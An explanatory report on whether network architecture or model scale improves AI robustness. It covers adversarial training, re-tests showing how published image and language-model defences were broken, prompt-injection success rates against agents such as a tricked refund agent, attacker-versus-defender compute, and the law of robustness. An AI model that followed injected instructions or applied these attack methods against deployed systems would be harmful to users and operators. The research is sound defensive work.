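# Does architecture or scale make large AI systems more robust?

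## What robustness, architecture and scale mean here

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing when someone tampers with its inputs to make it fail or when those inputs differ from its training data. Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of parameters, numbers that are set during training. Such a network can score almost perfectly on a standard test and then fail when a test input is changed in a way a person can't see. Some people hope this problem will fade as networks grow and train on more data. Their hope fits Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that take advantage of growing computation outperform methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. Others think larger networks will have the same weakness and that the design has to change.

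Developers need the answer to decide whether to wait for larger models or redesign the ones they have. Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) and a malicious email tricks it into paying out refunds. If larger models stop failing this way, the company can limit the damage and buy the next model. Otherwise, the next model will probably have the same vulnerability and more authority, so the company should change the network, or the software around it, now.

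### Attacks, unfamiliar inputs and ordinary use

People use "robust" for several different properties, and official definitions don't do much to separate them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" and reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. One quality model from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC treats robustness as part of reliability. The properties are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one kind of failure may not fix another.

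An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. For example, a spammer appends ten meaningless word fragments to an email, and a filter that used to catch the message lets it through. The spammer can try thousands of endings and keep the one that works, so robustness to attacks depends on the worst case. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simple one-step attack on the pixels cut a network's accuracy at reading handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

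Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a stronger one gives a lower number. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rate, which takes only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and measures the share it gets wrong afterwards. Excluding the inputs it already got wrong avoids mistaking poor accuracy for vulnerability to attack. If a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 emails correctly before an attack and 45 after it, its robust accuracy is 45% and the attack success rate is 50%.

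Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can occur without an attacker. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned from clean, sunny-day images and struggles in the rain. Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift by accuracy on a deliberately different test set, such as photographs with added blur and noise. Because a generally better model tends to score higher there too, some also compute effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts. An attacker also shifts the distribution, as *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) points out, so what separates adversarial robustness from robustness to distribution shift is the attacker's intent to find the input that will do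 the most harm. Standard tests also treat the two separately. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes RobustBench, which ranks models under attack, and WILDS, which tests them under distribution shift.

Then there is reliability, which here means how consistently a system gives correct or acceptable results over repeated ordinary use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate it with an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. They leave attacks out of their study altogether. One of their measures, outcome consistency, runs each task several times, takes the share of successful runs $\hat{p}$, computes

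$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

and averages the result over tasks. Three successes in five give 0.04. Five in five give 1, and so do none in five, because an agent that always fails at the same task is at least predictable. Two agents can therefore have the same 60% accuracy and sit near opposite ends of this scale: one succeeds three times in five at everything, while the other always manages the same 60% of tasks and never the rest. The second is much easier to live with, since its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

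### What counts as scale and what counts as architecture

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute. Developers can raise the first two separately, and together they largely determine the third, which researchers count in floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOPs per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to a version of Meta's Llama with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, giving about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs.

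Compute used for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated against it as it learns, should be counted separately because it can be large or tiny compared with the rest. In image recognition, the usual version takes nine times as much compute per training iteration, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. In some of their experiments, Howe and colleagues used only 0.001% of the compute that had gone into the model's original training. Inference-time compute is what a trained model uses while producing an answer, for instance when a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Attackers use compute too, so anyone claiming that "scale" favours the defender should state how much the attacker was allowed.

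"Architecture" also has two common meanings. The narrow one is the structure of a neural network, which includes its types of layers, how they are connected and its shape, but not its size or training. Most comparisons involve two families, convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to a small pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine these local responses into larger shapes. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as image patches or the tokens of a text. Its central operation, self-attention, lets each piece draw information directly from every other piece, however far apart they are.

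This report calls the wider meaning of architecture system design: the arrangement of software, permissions and checks around a model. A refund agent that needs a human signature above 100 dollars contains the same network as one that doesn't, but a successful attack on it costs far less. System design includes the scaffold, an external structure that lets a model use tools or break a task into steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best scaffolds gave a gain of almost 40% over minimally scaffolded models on a software-engineering benchmark in late 2024, when the gap was widest. That gain is in capability, not robustness, but it shows how much results can change when the network doesn't.

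Robustness also depends on the training recipe, which is separate from both architecture and scale. The recipe includes the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), data augmentation (distorting training examples to add variety), schedule and objective. Its effects are easily credited to the architecture trained with it. As Bai, Mei and colleagues noted in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), image transformers normally train with strong augmentation, including a method that mixes patches from different pictures, while the standard recipe for convolutional networks had none of this. This training, rather than self-attention, makes an attack that sticks a patch onto an image less unfamiliar to the transformer.

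The kind of training data matters separately from its amount, because a model learns different things from five million poor images than from five million good ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained image classifiers on synthetic images from seven generators of differing quality, and treated quality as a separate variable from quantity.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a contest that the developer stages inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues put it in a form that later work still uses. For a training set of $n$ examples it comes to this:

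$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker may change each input by adding any $\delta_i$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The goal is to choose the parameters that minimize the average loss over the training examples when every input has the most damaging allowed change.

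Read from the inside out, the formula is a loop. The inner step attacks. It starts from a small random change to the image, works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed range. For a single image, without the subscripts:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

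The gradient $\nabla_{\delta}L$ gives the direction that increases the loss, $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ pulls the perturbation back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Bartoldson and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their attack takes ten steps of 2 levels each, enough for a pixel to cross from one end of its allowed range to the other.

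The outer step then treats the attacked image as an ordinary training example, with its original label, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. This changes the network, so the old attack is no longer the most damaging one. The inner step therefore has to run again on every new batch, which is why this training takes more computation.

Much depends on how well the inner step finds the worst-case change. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a one-step attack that could make large changes, the networks learned to resist that attack but not the multi-step version. The multi-step attack seems to come much closer to the true worst case. From 100,000 random starting points around a single image, it kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is good evidence, though not proof, that there was no far worse change nearby. A digit-reading network trained against the multi-step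 attack was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attacks it was tested on.

The protection extends only to the set $\mathcal{S}$. A network trained against tiny changes in brightness has no guarantee against fog or a sticker. Text needs a different kind of set. Howe and colleagues, for example, let the attacker append a short string of tokens to the prompt.

### Why released models cannot settle the question

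One shortcut is to compare models on the market and check whether the bigger or newer ones are more robust. Several groups have done this and found only a loose relationship. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much the scores of ten models fell under disturbances. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which were one point apart on a general capability index, differed more than tenfold in how much they lost on one benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 models in a public attack competition.

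Those attacks were prompt injections, text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *INFUSE* (2026) tested the same weakness. In its results for three OpenAI models, an automated judge found that attacks had compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. These results could suggest that newer models are safer, or that smaller ones are, but they don't isolate the effect of either. A new release may differ from the last in parameters, data, training recipe, safety training and network structure all at once, and companies publish few of these details.

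*RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, acknowledges that model size in its sample varied together with model family, alignment procedure (the training that shapes how a model behaves) and the company serving the model. These other differences could produce a strong correlation between size and robustness even if size doesn't help, or they could offset a real benefit from size and leave the correlation weak.

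A matched comparison can separate the effects of architecture, size, data and training recipe by changing one and holding the others fixed. Early claims that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks did not rest on matched comparisons. Bai and colleagues pointed out that the usual comparison was between a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters and a transformer of about 86 million, trained with different recipes. They instead chose a transformer of about 22 million parameters, trained both networks for the same number of passes through the data, and started the comparison from nearly equal ordinary accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

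Matching training conditions is hard because a recipe that works for one network can fail for another. When Bai and colleagues trained the convolutional network with the transformer's optimiser, its adversarial training collapsed. Comparing sizes is also hard, because changing the number of parameters means changing the training data or the compute too. The Pythia family, which Howe and colleagues used, is about as clean a set of models for comparing sizes as exists. Its ten language models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same public text. But with the data held fixed, the largest model used about 850 times the training compute of the smallest, by the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token. Holding compute fixed instead would have meant training the largest model on far less text.

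Even a perfect experiment may not show whether architecture or scale matters more for robustness. The following example uses invented numbers for four networks trained on the same data with the same recipe and tested against the same attack.

| Robust accuracy (invented) | Small | Large | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Transformer | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Effect of architecture | +4 | +10 | |

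Greater size adds 12 points for the convolutional network and 18 for the transformer. Switching to a transformer adds 4 points when the network is small and 10 when it is large. The difference is 6 points either way (18 minus 12, or 10 minus 4). Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the extra 6 points appear only when both changes are made together.

How much of the 22-point rise from 40 to 62 comes from size depends on which change is made first. If a developer enlarges the network and then redesigns it, size adds 12 points and architecture adds 10. If the developer redesigns it first, size adds 18 and architecture adds 4. Both splits are correct for their own order. They differ by 6 points because that part of the gain comes from combining the two changes and can't be assigned to either alone. Size adds more than architecture in both orders here, but this depends on the particular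 scores. If the large convolutional network scored 48 instead of 52, enlarging first would give 8 points to size and 14 to architecture, while redesigning first would still give 18 and 4.

The separate cells of the table are more useful than any overall verdict for deciding what to do next. Someone with the small convolutional network gains more by scaling it up, if the budget allows, than by changing its architecture. Someone with the large one can gain 10 points by changing the architecture at the same size.

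## Sutton's argument and what it implies for robustness

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this mostly to the exponentially falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case building in knowledge of the problem is nearly the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

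He bases this on four observations about the history of the field:

1. Researchers keep building what they know into their systems.
2. It helps at first, every time, and it's satisfying to do.
3. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even block further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more and more computation into search and learning.

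Sutton singles out search and learning because they seem able to use any amount of computation. Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the best, and learning means adjusting the system to data or experience.

Sutton takes his examples from games and perception. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, but its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical systems that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with deep neural networks.

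Sutton concedes that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, though only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. An invariance keeps the output the same when the input changes in a particular way, so that a network recognizes a cat whether it is in the left or right half of a photograph. This is a small piece of robustness that people built in by hand. The essay doesn't otherwise discuss robustness, whether to attacks or to unfamiliar inputs, and it lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in.

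### Three claims about robustness

Someone who applies the essay to robustness could mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each.

**(a) Larger models become robust by themselves.** *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains why people hope for this. Researchers have written some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem, while other problems that resisted more than a decade of research gave way to more computation and data. A matched comparison would refute the claim if, under ordinary training, the same attack succeeded as often on larger models as on smaller ones. Sutton's cases support the claim less than they seem to, because in each of them the computation went directly into what researchers wanted, such as winning at chess or transcribing speech, whereas claim (a) requires robustness to arise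 as a by-product of training for something else.

**(b) General methods that turn computation into robustness beat hand-built defences.** The main candidate is adversarial training, which combines the two methods Sutton favours. Its inner step searches for a damaging change, and its outer step learns from that change. Refuting this claim would require a hand-built defence that holds against attackers who know how it works, beats adversarial training with the same amount of computation, and keeps beating it as computation grows.

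**(c) Hand-built defences help now, and general methods overtake them later.** This claim is the closest to what Sutton observed. It is false if hand-built defences don't help even at first, or if one of them keeps its lead as computation grows. "Later" sets no deadline, so anyone who makes this claim should name a date or an amount of computation.

A developer can reject the hope that larger models become robust by themselves and still think that adversarial training is the best use of a large budget. That developer has a reason to spend money on making the current model robust instead of waiting for the next, larger one.

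### What happened to hand-built defences

The best historical evidence for general methods comes from a re-test of defences for image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested defences from nine papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the defence. Seven of the nine defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", which made the gradient useless to an attacker. The standard attack therefore got stuck, even though changes to the image that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that worked around this and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

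One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but calculated the slope as if each jump were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 0% with changes of about 8 brightness levels per pixel.

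Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack that would cover many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The defence therefore relied on attackers having too little computation. Athalye and colleagues had enough to break it by averaging the gradient over the random choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

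Both surviving defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other network was trained partly on attacks prepared in advance against a different network. Against changes half as large, it kept only 15% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' method kept more than 70%.

Some of the nine papers had combined a hand-built defence with adversarial training, and these combinations are the most informative part of the re-test. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under the stronger attack, well below adversarial training alone. This is probably because the network had trained only against a weak attack that the encoding disrupted. PixelDefend, which used a second network to clean up each image before classification, also gave no improvement over adversarial training alone.

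These results support claim (b) and count against claim (c), because most of the hand-built defences didn't provide the short-term help that Sutton's pattern predicts and only looked helpful under weak tests. The sample is small, though, and Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs of security, so their results don't show that every designed defence fails. And a network that misclassifies more than half of its attacked images is far from safe.

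*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the early adversarially trained networks withstood many thorough evaluations, unlike most defences of that period. Adversarial training has improved since then. According to the same paper, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench ranking had risen to 71% by 2023, from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The top models were often very large and came from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. The record was still barely above 70% when Bartoldson and colleagues reviewed it in 2024.

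Language models have repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The learned defences did no better than the hand-built ones, which doesn't help Sutton's argument. Those that trained the model on examples of attacks did about as badly as those that only added instructions to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues see the same mistake here as in the early work on images, where networks trained on a fixed or weak set of attacks failed against new ones. In their account, only training that optimises attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against those kinds of attack. In Sutton's terms, a defence trained on a fixed list of attacks uses learning but not enough search.

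### Attackers buy computation too

In Sutton's chess example, falling computing prices helped the machine but not Kasparov, and in his speech recognition example, nobody was trying to make the system fail. Security is different because an attacker can buy the same chips as the defender at the same price.

Cheaper computation therefore favours the defender only if attacks get harder faster than defences get more expensive. A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose that breaking a defence that cost $D$ units of computation takes

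$$A = kD^{p}$$

units, where $k$ and $p$ are constants. Now let the price of computation halve, so that both sides can afford twice as much. The defender spends $2D$, which multiplies the cost of an attack by $2^{p}$, while the attacker's budget has only doubled. If $p$ is greater than 1, the defender gains. If it is less than 1, the attacker does, and each further fall in price makes things worse.

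Cheap computation favours the defender in cryptography, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the defender. Defences for neural networks have shown no comparable advantage. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which a cluster of ordinary chips can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure just because the attack takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar point in 2018, that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Howe and colleagues found that attacks gained more from computation than adversarial training did in every language model they studied, although larger adversarially trained models might give the defender the advantage in the long run.

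Two further things favour the attacker. First, as Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Second, a developer who publishes a model's parameters can't change the defence in the published copies, and computation keeps getting cheaper for as long as people use them. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can retrain it and limit how many attempts each customer gets. This advantage comes from controlling access, so a company with a small model has it too.

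### Average accuracy and the worst case

In Sutton's examples, a system succeeds by winning or being right most of the time. A speech recogniser that mishears one word in a thousand is very good by that standard, but an attacker wants to find that word and trigger the error whenever it matters.

The gap between the two standards is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose a spam filter wrongly accepts each variant of a malicious message with probability $q$, independently of the others. A spammer who tries $n$ variants gets at least one through with probability

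$$1-(1-q)^{n}$$

If the filter accepts one variant in 10,000, a spammer who tries 10,000 variants has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer improves the filter so that it accepts only one in a million, the same 10,000 tries give the spammer about a 1% chance, but a million tries bring it back to 63%. The spammer therefore needs a hundred times as many attempts to overcome the hundredfold improvement. This is valuable when attempts are expensive, but much less so when a computer makes them for almost nothing. Real attackers usually do better than random guessing, because they can follow a gradient or learn from each failure.

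This is a serious problem for the hope that larger models become robust by themselves. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training data, so an input that almost never occurs has almost no influence on the result, however much damage it could do. More parameters and data may still reduce errors on such inputs, but the training objective gives no particular reason to expect it. The problem is less serious for claim (b), because adversarial training puts the worst case into the objective.

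Games fall somewhere between the two standards. A chess opponent does look for weaknesses, and search works very well against opponents who play in ordinary ways. But Kasparov couldn't play a million private games against a frozen copy of Deep Blue to find its mistakes. Opponents trained in roughly this way against a fixed Go program have since beaten superhuman Go programs.

### Architecture as a way to use computation

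Sutton distinguishes methods that keep improving with more computation from methods that don't. A network architecture can be either kind, so his distinction doesn't match the choice between architecture and scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much language-model training has gained from better algorithms, including architecture. It expresses this as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old algorithm needs computation $C$ to reach some level of performance and a new one needs $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. The gain is a function of $C$, so the same invention can have a larger gain at one scale than at another.

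Gundlach and colleagues found that changes to components such as normalisation, the optimiser and the encoding of word positions mostly cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two each, and by roughly the same factor across the scales they tested. Replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer saved much more, and the saving grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to a large 2023 training run of about $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, they estimate that the switch to an early transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

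At that scale, all the improvements they counted come to a factor of about 3,360, against less than 100 at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better division of computation between parameters and training data account for 88% of the larger figure. So most design changes did little, as Sutton would expect, and one new architecture helped a great deal, but mainly for those with enough computation to benefit. The factor of 352 depends on both architecture and scale, so it makes little sense to credit it to either alone.

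The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also measured how well models predict text, not how robust they are. But if robustness behaves similarly, researchers who compare two designs on small networks could miss most of the difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt small models but help large ones. A laboratory that screens defences on small models would reject such an algorithm.

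Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, points out that the vision transformer dropped the assumptions behind convolution, and it reached the best image recognition results of its time once it was trained on more than 300 million images. With enough data, even the built-in knowledge that Sutton had allowed was unnecessary. However, people also designed self-attention, the mechanism that replaced convolution.

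### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity is still involved but has moved. People designed convolution so that a network wouldn't have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from data would have taken many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, the training procedure and the data. Brooks wants researchers to compare everything each approach requires, including human work and energy.

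One of Brooks's examples is about robustness. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Brooks says no human would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He blames the network's lack of built-in colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour under different lighting. He thinks tens of millions of training images were too few to teach it, and that collecting enough would be just another way of building the knowledge in.

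Brooks doesn't report a test of this remedy. It might well help with ordinary changes in lighting, which don't adapt to the defence. The 2018 re-test gives reason to doubt that it would help against an attacker, because an attacker who knows that a network relies on colour can include colour in the search for a damaging change, just as Athalye and colleagues included the random resizing.

His broader point is harder to dismiss because it also applies to adversarial training. A person still has to choose which changes the network trains against, and "any change that wouldn't fool a person" is much harder to specify than "any change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel".

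### Sutton in 2025 and the argument in 2026

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger language models. When Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of a losing approach that relies on human knowledge.

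He was even more sceptical about unfamiliar inputs. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, "will not make you generalize well." The procedure finds a solution to the problems in the training data. Sutton argued that when several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure favours one that also works on new problems, so researchers have to tinker until they find one. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had already been trained on, which makes them a poor way to do science.

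Sutton's view doesn't settle whether larger models become robust by themselves, but people who believe they do can't cite him in support. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that may not hold for the next 70. He raised a security problem too, which he called a big concern. Future AI systems might send out copies to learn things and then absorb what the copies bring back, which could contain viruses or hidden goals. He didn't suggest that more computation would solve this problem.

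Defenders of scaling mostly argue about capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes long-run progress to computation, data and algorithmic efficiency, and uses Go and speech recognition as examples, as Sutton did. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also says that leading language models are often unreliable on long tasks with many steps. Developers can't infer from a steady rise in capability how a model will behave under attack.

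Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI and that the architecture has to change. A language model predicts each word, whereas his alternative predicts a compressed summary of what comes next and leaves out the details. According to Transformer, a robot running one such model from Meta moved objects it had never seen before. This is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, although a single demonstration can't show how much of the success came from the architecture. It's more doubtful that the design would help against attacks. PixelDefend tried something similar, cleaning up images before classifying them to remove an attacker's tiny changes, and accuracy under attack fell to 9%. A network that discards fine detail might also fail to remove those changes.

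The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for new designs, including ones that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. His 2026 post *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* cites a disappointing model from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI "was not built right first time around". These cases don't show that scale has stopped working, because the two companies may have spent their money badly, and neither case includes a measurement of robustness.

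## Why resistance to small input changes may require large models

There is a mathematical reason to expect small models to be fragile. A model that has memorised noisy training data can keep its output stable under small input changes only if it has many more parameters than memorising the data requires. This might explain why small models fail, but having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that a large model will be robust.

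The result measures stability by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Suppose a classifier scores photographs from −1 for a cat to 1 for a dog, and one photograph scores 0.6. Each photograph is treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel value, and distance is the straight-line distance between points. If the classifier's Lipschitz constant is 2, an attacker has to move the photograph a distance of at least 0.3 to bring its score down to zero. If the constant is 20, a distance of 0.03 might be enough.

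### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. With high probability over the choice of training data, every model $f$ in the class they consider satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

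where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The model has $p$ parameters and trains on $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with $d$ dimensions and a label $y_i$ between −1 and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the part of the labels that no model can predict. Wrong labels are one source of it. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. A model whose training error is below $\sigma^2$ must have memorised some of this noise, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far below it has gone.

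Solving $n$ equations normally takes $n$ unknowns, so about $n$ parameters should be enough to fit $n$ examples. With $p=n$, however, the Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt d$ under the law, which is 10 for data with 100 dimensions. Keeping it from growing with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many. Halving the lower bound takes four times as many parameters, because $p$ is under a square root.

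The theorem needs three main assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, since otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly. The parameters must be of limited size, and a small change to them must change the model's output only slightly. And the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all of them:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

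Here $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant and $c$ depends on the data. With $d=1000$ and $c=L=1$, the chance that the output differs from its average by more than 0.2 is at most about four in a billion. A bound of this form holds for suitably scaled Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, so the data can form separate clusters, such as one per digit.

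### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are pure noise, each +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin.

1. Fix one function $f$ before drawing the data. To fit the labels, it has to output +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the rest.
2. The average output of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of these two values. By isoperimetry, the inputs on which $f$ takes that value have a total probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, leaving out constants.
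3. About $n/2$ examples have to land in this tiny region. They are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the chance that $f$ fits all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
4. A model with $p$ parameters offers many functions to try. Rounding each parameter to one of $K$ values leaves $K^p=e^{p\log K}$ of them, or roughly $e^p$ if we ignore the logarithm. Rounding loses little, because small changes to the parameters barely change the output.
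5. The chance that any of these functions fits is therefore at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L\ge\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Real labels are only partly noise. Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part and a noise term $z_i$, and show that a model with training error below $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ almost certainly has an average $f(x_i)z_i$ of at least $\varepsilon/4$. Its outputs must therefore correlate with the noise, and the same counting argument limits how strongly a smooth function's outputs can do so.

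Step 4 relies on the limit on parameter size. Without it, a single parameter could index far more than $e^1$ functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that uses this to break the law. However, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026), a preprint, proves that the law holds, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with standard piecewise-linear units and weights of any size.

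### What the law predicts for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with an experiment on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had started with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every image the same label, although networks of that size could classify digits accurately after ordinary training. As Bubeck and Sellke read the published curve, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than always naming the same digit, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

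To get a prediction from the law, they set $d$ to the effective dimension of MNIST images, which is the number of independent ways the images vary. Each image has 784 pixels, but the effective dimension is far lower because most arrangements of pixels don't look like digits. Taking it to be between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust model needs between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. This prediction overlaps with the upper part of the range in which Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust, and it is much closer to their results than the $10^4$ or so given by the rule of one parameter per example.

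For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each image. They predicted that a robust model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The networks trained robustly on ImageNet by 2021 had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

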